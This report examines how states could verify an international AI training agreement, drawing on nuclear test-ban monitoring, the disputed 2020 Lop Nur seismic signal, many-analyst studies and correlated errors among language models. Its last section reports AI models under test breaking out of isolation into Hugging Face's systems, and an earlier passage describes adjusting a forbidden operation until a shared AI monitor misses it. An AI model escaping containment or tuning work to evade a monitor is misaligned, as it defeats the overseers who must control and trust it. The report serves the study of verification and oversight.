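| Repeat 300 short stretches of every training run | About 200 AI chips in constant use | 20 to 40 engineers | Finding people who have trained large models |
| Repeat every training run in full | About 50,000 AI chips in constant use | Hundreds | Cost |
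| Judge 3,200 customers' requests a day from each facility | About 16 AI chips | 10 to 20 analysts | Having a capable AI model that the state trusts |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, using 200 chips to check a sample would cost about $5 million a year, which many governments could afford. Repeating every run in full would cost about $1.3 billion.

Engineers are harder to find. An analyst who has never trained a large model could run the software and still miss a misleading log, because she does not know what a normal one looks like. Most people with this experience work for a few companies, which pay far more than a geological institute or a radiation agency.

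A state needs a capable model because there are so many requests to check. At 3,200 a day from each of 20 facilities, there would be 64,000 a day, enough to occupy about 270 people if each request took two minutes. A model could do most of the reading on two eight-chip servers, but a state that can't train a good model would have to use someone else's. It could download one whose developer has published the weights and run it on its own machines, which would keep the records private. It would still struggle to find out whether the developer had trained the model to overlook certain violations, especially if the developer is from one of the states under inspection.

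Only the United States and China clearly have the chips, engineers and models. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, and France has a company that trains large ones, so they could probably repeat samples of a training run. Most other states could check little beyond inventories and power readings. In-facility analysis would be harder still, because each state is supposed to bring a computer it trusts. A state with no electronics industry would have to buy that computer, possibly from a government it is meant to check.

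Differences in states' ability to analyse the data matter mainly if the agreement includes states other than the United States and China, or if those two want other governments to believe them when they accuse each other.

### A patron or a common service

If Chile joined the agreement but could check only power readings, it could rely on an ally or a common technical centre, like the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, to analyse the rest.

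Relying on others would cost a state little. The test-ban organisation costs about $130 million a year, an average of $700,000 per signatory, which would pay for only two or three AI engineers at an assumed $300,000 each. Chile would also only need to follow another state's explanation of a violation, not find the violation itself. Recognising an eleven-year-old North Korean signal takes experience, but any analyst can compare the two recordings once someone has pointed it out. An ally that deliberately misread the data would risk exposure by any competent rival with the same records.

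This defence of relying on other states' analysis is convincing for the test ban, where every signatory can obtain the recordings. It is much weaker for AI, because the most informative records might never leave the monitored facility. If Washington announced that a Chinese training run had exceeded the limit and Beijing denied it, Chile would have no records to check and would have to choose which government to believe. An ally might also delay an accusation during trade talks, or expect Chile's support in return for its analysis.

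A common centre would reduce these political risks. The test-ban organisation had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025, which makes it hard for any one government to control the analysis. But an AI centre would have to recruit many of its specialists from American and Chinese companies, and each country would worry that specialists from the other's companies were protecting their former employers or collecting secrets for them.

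A common centre still looks like the better choice for most states if it publishes its methods and runs tests that members design, as the IDC does with national screening criteria. Smaller states could follow the Benelux example and pool their money to check the centre's work. At the prices assumed above, ten states sharing 30 engineers and 200 chips would each pay about $1.4 million a year. The engineers would still need the monitored states' permission to see the training records.

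## When states read the same data differently

Experts can study the same recording and still disagree about what caused the signal. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Its main public evidence came from one of the test ban's monitoring stations. Independent seismologists checked the recording within days and could neither confirm the accusation nor rule it out.

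### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in a speech in Geneva on 6 February. According to the official text, DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on that date, and had hidden them by decoupling, which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that much less of the energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. DiNanno gave no time, magnitude or other evidence.

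Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (Rodgers and Bermudez, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). Jeffrey Lewis, the arms-control researcher who had commented on the silent Russian stations, also found no sign of a test in public seismic data (Michigan Public, 2026).

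On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that station PS23 at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) gives the time as 09:18 UTC. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

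Floyd then said in a second statement that CTBTO's network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what had caused them.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only after 11 days. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was a response to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes. But most readers would have taken the first to mean that the network had recorded nothing of interest. One likely reason for the change is that Yeaw had supplied the time, which let analysts check a single minute of data instead of searching a whole day of background noise at every station. The reviewed bulletin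 also would not have listed an event that only one station detected, because of the IDC's three-station rule.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries the previous October, so China's suspicion was understandable. But Mukhatzhanova and Alvira point out in *Nuclear Testing* that China denied the test without commenting on the seismic events. China's earthquake stations are much closer to Lop Nur than Makanchi is, and publishing their recordings would have been the obvious way to refute the claim.

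Yeaw addressed the Geneva conference on 23 February. He called the event a "probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported, which is more cautious than his wording six days earlier. He also said that some countries might not fully trust American assessments and that more information would follow.

### What one station can show

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests, independently found the signal in the Makanchi data, so those who had examined the data did not dispute the recording itself.

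| Question | US officials | Test-ban organisation | NORSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a signal at 09:18 UTC? | Yes | Yes, from two events | Yes |
| Where did it come from? | The Lop Nur test site | Two points in the wider area | The Lop Nur region, with no precise location |
| What caused it? | A nuclear explosion | Impossible to say from these data | An explosion or a small earthquake |
| How large was it? | Magnitude 2.75 | Far below 500 tonnes | About 3 to 15 tonnes, if it was an explosion |

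A single station must estimate an event's location from the direction of the waves and the delay between the faster and slower ones. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated location by about 63 kilometres. The test-ban organisation's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Yet *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German policy institute SWP, treats it as established that the event occurred beneath the test site.

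The best evidence for an explosion is the relative strength of two types of seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mostly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves that move the rock from side to side. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake's shear waves are weaker in some directions than in others, and a single station may lie in a weak direction. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was also faint and that the event could still be natural.

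Analysts usually have much larger signals to work with. Ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Waves are ten times larger for each increase of one in magnitude, so the smallest of those tests made waves about 140 times as large as those of the disputed signal. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event near the site and found that its waves across central Asia looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

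Analysts could also interpret the 12-second gap between the two jolts in different ways. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses and causes a second jolt, but small earthquakes can also occur in quick succession, as Stone (2026) notes in *Can it Be An Earthquake*. SWP considers a nuclear test followed by a collapse the more likely explanation.

The published details fit that account poorly. A collapse happens where the explosion did, so the 60 kilometres between the two sets of coordinates would have to be a location error, which is possible with such weak data. The order of the signals is a bigger problem. *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, from Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes a post in which the seismologist Steven Gibbons noticed a signal about 10 seconds before the one the Americans compared with earthquakes. If these signals come from the same two events, the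 United States presented the second as the explosion, whereas SWP's account would make it the collapse. Yeaw described a single explosion.

### How large an explosion could hide

NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes assumes that the explosive was in close contact with the rock. The greatest reduction on record came from a cavity in salt, where decoupling made a test look 70 times smaller, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites. In hard rock the report expected a factor of 20 to 40:

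3 tonnes × 20 = 60 tonnes

15 tonnes × 40 = 600 tonnes

The same faint signal could therefore come from a few tonnes of ordinary explosives or from a nuclear test of several hundred tonnes. Experts also disagree on which factor suits the site. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake suited to decoupling, while Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock.

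SWP multiplies an American estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. The argument is circular because the yield is that large only if China decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the yield is 10 tonnes, which is small enough for chemical explosives, and the treaty permits those.

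Detecting radioactive gas would settle the matter, but nobody has announced a detection. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, though China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether Washington had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

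### Kitov's search for smaller events

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports the most thorough public search. Kitov, a Russian seismologist, had helped develop a more sensitive way of detecting events in the treaty's data. He knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, so he processed three days of recordings, from 21 to 23 June.

The IDC's standard detector responds to a rise in signal strength, while Kitov's method, waveform cross-correlation, searches for a particular shape. Suppose an earlier event produced the readings 1, −2, 2, −1 at some station. The program uses these readings as a template, which it slides along the new recording, multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results. Where the recording repeats the pattern, the total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Where it reads 2, 1, −1, −2, the signal is just as strong, but the total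 is 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The method can therefore distinguish a small event from equally strong noise if a similar event has happened nearby before.

Kitov chose 76 earlier events as templates for an area around Lop Nur roughly 750 kilometres across. His program then combined matches from different stations if their timing fit a single source to within two seconds. It reported 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. He takes this as a hint that most came from mining and other industry.

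The IDC's reviewed bulletin contained only one event in the area over those three days, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.9. The US Geological Survey lists what is almost certainly the same event at magnitude 4.1. The IDC puts its depth at zero and the Survey puts it at 10 kilometres, but both figures may be defaults that analysts use when they can't measure it. Kitov dismisses the event as a possible test because it was too strong, and Rodgers and Bermudez dismiss it because it was about 200 kilometres from the site.

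Kitov did not identify any of his 12 events as the test. No analyst had reviewed them, and the program could easily miss an explosion that had no similar event nearby to serve as a template. His study is more useful as a measure of background seismic activity. If the area has about ten detectable events a day, finding a small one on the day of an alleged test is very weak evidence by itself. The accusation depends on the signal's location and the type of waves, both of which were determined mainly from one station's data.

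### How two honest analysts can part

Suppose two analysts agree that a signal like the one at Makanchi is five times as likely if there was a nuclear test as if there wasn't. They can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about how likely a test was before seeing the signal, because each multiplies their own prior odds by five.

The first analyst starts at 1 per cent. Thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts have occurred in the region since 2003, and nobody has confirmed a Chinese test since 1996:

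1/99 × 5 = 0.05, or a probability of about 5 per cent

The second starts at 30 per cent. She knows that China has dug new tunnels at Lop Nur and is rapidly building warheads after only 45 past tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. She also knows that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its site as the United States allows near its own, according to Yeaw:

30/70 × 5 = 2.1, or a probability of about 68 per cent

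Neither has misread the data or made a mistake in the arithmetic. Stronger evidence would bring them together:

| How many times likelier the evidence is under a test | Analyst who starts at 1% | Analyst who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 46% |
| 5 | 5% | 68% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% |

They might also disagree about the factor of five, but this is easier to resolve. The factor is five if 80 per cent of explosions and 16 per cent of earthquakes near Lop Nur would produce this pattern at Makanchi, but it falls to two if 40 per cent of the earthquakes would. Anyone with the station's past recordings can count how often small earthquakes produce it.

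Explosions are harder to count, because few states have ever tested a nuclear device in a cavity. A Straits Times report, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026), describes how the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China. Other governments can use the recordings to revise their own estimates if Washington publishes them, but unpublished recordings would do little to persuade them.

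An AI agreement could have an advantage because auditors can repeat a stretch of training, whereas nobody can repeat an underground explosion to see whether it produces the same signal. If the declared code reliably fails to produce the recorded checkpoint, that evidence could be strong enough to outweigh most differences in what governments believed beforehand. Governments that saw only power readings could not run this check and would be in much the same position as the analysts of the Makanchi signal.

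### What the shared recording changed

The shared data made extreme claims hard to defend. After 17 February nobody could plausibly say that the network had recorded nothing, and the Americans could not claim a large test without also claiming that China had muffled it. Outsiders could check the American account against the recording instead of having to decide which government to believe.

States did not reach a common verdict on the data, and their positions depended largely on political sympathies. SWP advised Germany to take seriously the possibility that China had tested, while admitting that the evidence was inconclusive. Ahead of the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the United States to seek a statement of concern about China and were certain that the Non-Aligned states would not criticise China based on American claims.

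In a speech on 23 February, Robert Floyd said that the monitoring network was never meant to stand alone (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). On-site inspections and consultations between states could help settle disputes about explosions below 500 tonnes, but neither is available until the treaty enters into force. Even then, inspectors arriving six years after an explosion would find no aftershocks and much less radioactivity.

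### The North Korean test that may not have happened

An earlier dispute, over North Korea, began with radioactive evidence but no seismic evidence. Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon, or the atoms it decays into, in air that had passed over North Korea a few days before. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish physicist, argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012) that the likely source was secret nuclear testing.

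De Geer's most interesting clue was barium-140, which forms from the gas xenon-140. Xenon-140 has a half-life of about 14 seconds, so only about 5 per cent remains after a minute. Barium is a solid and would mostly stay underground, so the xenon must have escaped almost immediately. De Geer thought a leaking underground explosion explained this better than a reactor, where gases usually stay inside the fuel much longer. He first proposed that there had been two tests with yields of 50 to 200 tonnes, and later argued for a single test on 11 May.

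In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions and Time Periods in the Past* (2012), Schaff, Kim and Richards searched a Chinese station's recordings for the missing seismic waves on five days that matched De Geer's scenarios, using known North Korean explosions as templates. They found none, and concluded that no explosion above about one tonne had taken place in close contact with the rock near the test site on those days. A 50-tonne test could still have been hidden if a cavity had reduced its signal by a factor of 50. Hiding a 200-tonne test would have required a factor of 200, nearly three times the largest reduction on record.

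Zhang and Wen then seemed to find the missing signal. *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* (2015) reported a tiny event at the test site just after midnight UTC, with a magnitude of about 1.4 and waves like an explosion's, and estimated its yield at about three tonnes. This second kind of evidence appeared to support De Geer, although the explosion was far smaller than he had proposed, unless a cavity had muffled it.

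Kim, Richards, Schaff and Koch (2017) re-examined the same event in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They compared the strength of its compressional and shear waves with those of known explosions and earthquakes in the area, and concluded that it was more likely an earthquake. The comparison was convincing because North Korea had by then conducted several announced tests, which modern stations in the region had recorded clearly. Analysts of the 2020 event have no similar set of recent, confirmed explosions at Lop Nur to compare it with, because China's last declared test there was in 1996.

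The later study removed the main seismic support for a North Korean test, but it could not explain the barium. A scientist who finds De Geer's isotope evidence convincing can still believe there was a very small or well-muffled explosion, but can no longer cite the 12 May event as good evidence for it.

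## Whether independent re-analysis catches more errors

The dispute over the seismic signal of June 2020 showed that governments can share data and still reach different conclusions. Sharing might still have the more modest benefit of letting one analyst catch a violation that another missed. This will happen less often if the analysts tend to miss the same violations.

Suppose two national data centres each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one centre makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But some violations are harder to spot than others, and the two centres may use the same software or make the same assumptions. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each centre misses a share m of violations and their errors have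 a correlation r:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each centre has a miss rate of m = 0.2 and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.5, both centres miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent, of cases. The second centre then catches only 8 of the 20 percentage points that the first one missed, compared with 16 if their misses were independent.

Using more than two centres barely reduces the share of violations missed. A correlation of 0.5 can arise if a shared cause makes all the centres give the same answer in half of all cases, and they judge independently in the rest. Ten such centres would all miss 10 per cent of violations, compared with 12 per cent for two. A mistake that several analysts make because of a shared cause is called a common-mode error.

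### One alarm or a majority

More analysts also produce more false alarms. If ten states each wrongly flag 5 per cent of lawful training runs, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given lawful run is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Twenty lawful runs a year would lead to about eight disputes.

States could agree to act only when several of them raise the alarm. The table compares three such rules with relying on a single state, using the same simple model with a correlation of 0.5.

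| Who must raise the alarm | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Missed violations, independent errors | Missed violations, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state working alone | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Any of ten states | 40% | 23% | Under 0.001% | 10% |
| At least three of ten | 1% | 3% | 0.01% | 10% |
| At least six of ten | Under 0.001% | 2.5% | 3% | 12% |

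If the errors were independent, a threshold of three would work very well. With a correlation of 0.5, no threshold brings the share of missed violations below 10 per cent, so states would gain more from making their analysts less alike than from debating the voting rule.

The best rule also depends on what an alarm leads to. If it only obliges the monitored state to supply more records, eight false alarms a year are tolerable, and any state should be able to raise an alarm. One state's opinion is not enough if the alarm leads to sanctions or the end of the agreement. The test ban treaty sensibly separates raising a concern from acting on it, since any member could request an on-site inspection but the Executive Council would have to approve it.

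Counting alarms treats all ten analysts as equally good. If they were, a lone alarm would almost certainly be false, because about eight of them should have noticed a real violation. But a state with better engineers, or an informant inside the laboratory, might be the only one able to detect a violation, and a majority rule would discard that state's finding.

### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

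Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees. They asked whether referees give players with dark skin more red cards, which send a player off. The teams included 61 analysts, and their leaders worked in 13 countries. Each team chose its own method, then read other teams' comments on it and could revise it before submitting a final result.

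The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median result was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

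Most of the disagreement came from defensible choices. To make fair comparisons, the teams adjusted for 21 combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or height. They also used different statistical models, and 11 of the 15 teams that chose one common type found an effect, compared with 3 of the 6 that chose another. One team leader suspected that including a player's club and league explained some of the negative findings. Other analysts questioned that choice because the data listed only each player's club at the time of collection, while the red cards came from his whole career.

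The teams' expertise explained little of the spread in their results. Among the teams with the most statistical experience, 78 per cent found an effect, compared with 68 per cent of the rest. The median result was 1.31 for methods that other teams rated highly and 1.28 for those they rated lower. Team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their results.

The disagreement was smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48, and the two largest had very wide margins of error. Two teams arrived at the same ratio, 1.28, but one calculated a margin of error from 1.04 to 1.57 and reported an effect, while the other's ran from 0.77 to 2.13, which included the possibility of no effect. They gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question because their margins differed. Two national centres would likewise reach opposite verdicts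 if their estimates fell on either side of a limit on training compute, so they should exchange their estimates and margins as well as their verdicts.

Discussing their results with each other also helped the teams. Afterwards, 78 per cent of the analysts agreed that dark-skinned players received more red cards and that the reason was unknown.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Brain scans are closer to raw monitoring data, because analysts must process them heavily before they can see anything. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. The scans came from 108 people who were making decisions about risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, and each hypothesis was a yes-or-no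 question about activity in one region of the brain. Teams could start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had partly processed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that no two teams followed the same steps.

*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the experiment, lists how many teams answered yes to each hypothesis. About 84 per cent did so on one hypothesis and 6 per cent on some others, so most teams agreed on those. On five hypotheses, the share was between 22 and 37 per cent. At 37 per cent, two teams picked at random would disagree 47 per cent of the time. The commentary attributes the disagreement partly to the yes-or-no format, and the same explanation could apply to the football study.

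Both experiments measured disagreement, which is easier to observe than error. Nobody knows the true answer about the referees, so that experiment can't show which teams missed something. Simulated data would avoid this problem, but *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* found that teams can reach different results even with a simulated brain scan.

Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the disagreement among analysts given the same data to avoidable pitfalls. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a method that measures brain activity with light, found that teams disagreed substantially, particularly about individual participants, and that their results depended partly on how they processed the data.

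Governments could therefore reduce disputes and false alarms by agreeing on a standard method of analysis. But if the method failed to detect some violations, every centre that used it would be likely to miss the same ones. That makes a standard method a poor choice if the purpose of sharing raw data is to catch violations. Agreeing on definitions, such as which operations count towards a limit, is much safer than agreeing on the analysis.

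### AI analysts with a stake in the answer

National centres would leave much of the data analysis to AI. Several research groups have repeated the many-analyst experiments with AI agents, which are programs that write and run their own analysis.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six questions about it. The agents ran on two Claude models and disagreed much as people do, though over a narrower range. A single choice often explained the spread. For trading volume, 95 per cent of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

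Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it substantially, but largely because they imitated those reports. In early trials, agents with access to one another's files also copied results. Agreement between national centres would therefore be much stronger evidence if each centre submitted a hash commitment to its result before any of them published.

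An AI analyst's instructions also affect what it finds. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the football one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most extreme instructions, which told the agent to search for supporting results, than under instructions that described the hypothesis as implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference.

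Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving agents a stated belief could be enough to shift their results. The agents all used the same model and data, but some received a short paragraph stating that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and others received one stating that it strengthens support. None were instructed to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were almost the same at first but diverged during the search, until the gap was 72 per cent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The long search may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and his co-workers.

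Reviewers could rarely identify a slanted report. Across this and three other topics, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 78 per cent of a sample of 40. A government could therefore bias its AI analyst towards accusing a rival without other governments finding anything obviously wrong with the result.

Other governments could test an accusation if they had the raw data. Miao and colleagues propose running many plausible analyses and calculating what share of them would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. At their cost of $1.68 per agent, 200 agents would cost about $340. If only two of the 200 found a violation as large as the accuser reported, other governments would have good reason to ask how the accuser had chosen its method. This is an advantage of distributing the data, because a state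 that received only the accuser's report could not run the test.

### How often models make the same mistake

If two models disagree because of their instructions, that does not show that they have different blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

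Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. A Meta model and a later version of it that could also read images shared 97 per cent of their wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer shared over 99 per cent, although neither company has publicly described a connection. Two governments could therefore buy models from different companies and still get effectively the same analysis. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

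The 60 per cent figure leaves out every question that only one model got wrong, so it is not a correlation and cannot be used in the formula for two centres. Two later studies provide figures that can be used there. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured the errors of 15 leading models on two sets of questions, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of models that judged which of two answers was better.

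| Models compared | Correlation of errors | Violations both would miss if each missed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 leading models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 11% |
| 15 leading models, harder questions | 0.38 | 10% |
| Leading models from different companies, as judges | 0.42 | 11% |
| Different Gemini models, as judges | 0.40 | 10% |
| A leading model and an open-weight model, as judges | 0.07 | 5% |

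The assumed correlation of 0.5 is thus slightly pessimistic for two leading models. Using a model from a second company made no difference in the judging test. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download, made a large difference, but the open-weight models in that test were less accurate. A second analyst that misses 40 per cent of violations may be worse than one that misses 20 per cent but shares some of the first analyst's errors.

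Other studies measured the size of errors in numerical answers, so their correlations are only loosely comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.65 when small models made rough estimates of quantities, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. The most encouraging result is from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, although the errors of eight other models in the study had an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation depends on the task, so a result from a quiz or a forecasting contest may not apply to training logs.

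Averages for pairs of models also understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a standard description of a group, in which each model's tendency to err combines a shared factor with random noise of its own. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* fitted this kind of description to its pairwise correlations, but the fitted version predicted far fewer questions that every model would get wrong than there were. All 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other. These counts are small, but the gap between prediction and result remained when the comparison included only one model from each company.

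A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single analyst. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. States that acted only when most AI analysts raised an alarm could dismiss correct alarms in the same way.

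*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) advises using models from at least two providers and running each analysis many times. Repetition removes random variation, but a model that misinterprets a record will usually make the same mistake again. Using a second provider does not guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different families, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

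None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists similar training text as one possible cause, along with the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. An audit found likely mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the key's answers, but removing them barely changed the shared error, so they were not the main cause. The effect of copying is much clearer, because two identical models make identical systematic errors, which takes the share that both miss back to about 20 per cent.

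Copying would be common under an AI agreement, because most states would have to download a model. Ten states that use the same open-weight model would catch few errors that one of them would miss alone. The monitored state could also download the model and adjust a forbidden operation until the model no longer detected it. All ten states would then miss the violation, and extra audits would not help, because the 3/n bound applies only to violations that an auditor can recognise.

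Before relying on independent re-analysis, governments could measure how often different centres miss the same violations by planting violations in realistic test data. If two centres each missed 20 per cent of 200 planted violations, both would miss about 8 of the same ones if their errors were independent, and about 24 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. Exercises like those that test-ban centres already hold would suit this test, provided the planted violations included tricks designed to fool AI models.

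### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation that followed is a rare case of an AI company sharing sensitive logs with outside analysts. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, and the outside analysts published theirs the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three wrote a joint report, so there was only one outside analysis to compare with OpenAI's.

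The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to examine more data. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the models had used, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. OpenAI also let them question its researchers and gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis.

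OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. One cut they noted concerned how the main model had been trained and used, which OpenAI treated as intellectual property.

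METR has described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators had only some of what METR described.

| Access that METR recommends | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the incident |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
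| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

More data improved the analysis. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for any contact with the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. A verifying state that accepted the host's first selection of records would miss this benefit.

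The investigators also used the two kinds of record to check for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the models in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although missing passages meant they could see only a little over 90 per cent of it. They also found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

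The weakest part of the re-analysis was its dependence on OpenAI's own AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident had been running on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors they were slow to notice and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. If OpenAI's staff used the same model to read the same transcripts, both groups could have made the same mistakes.

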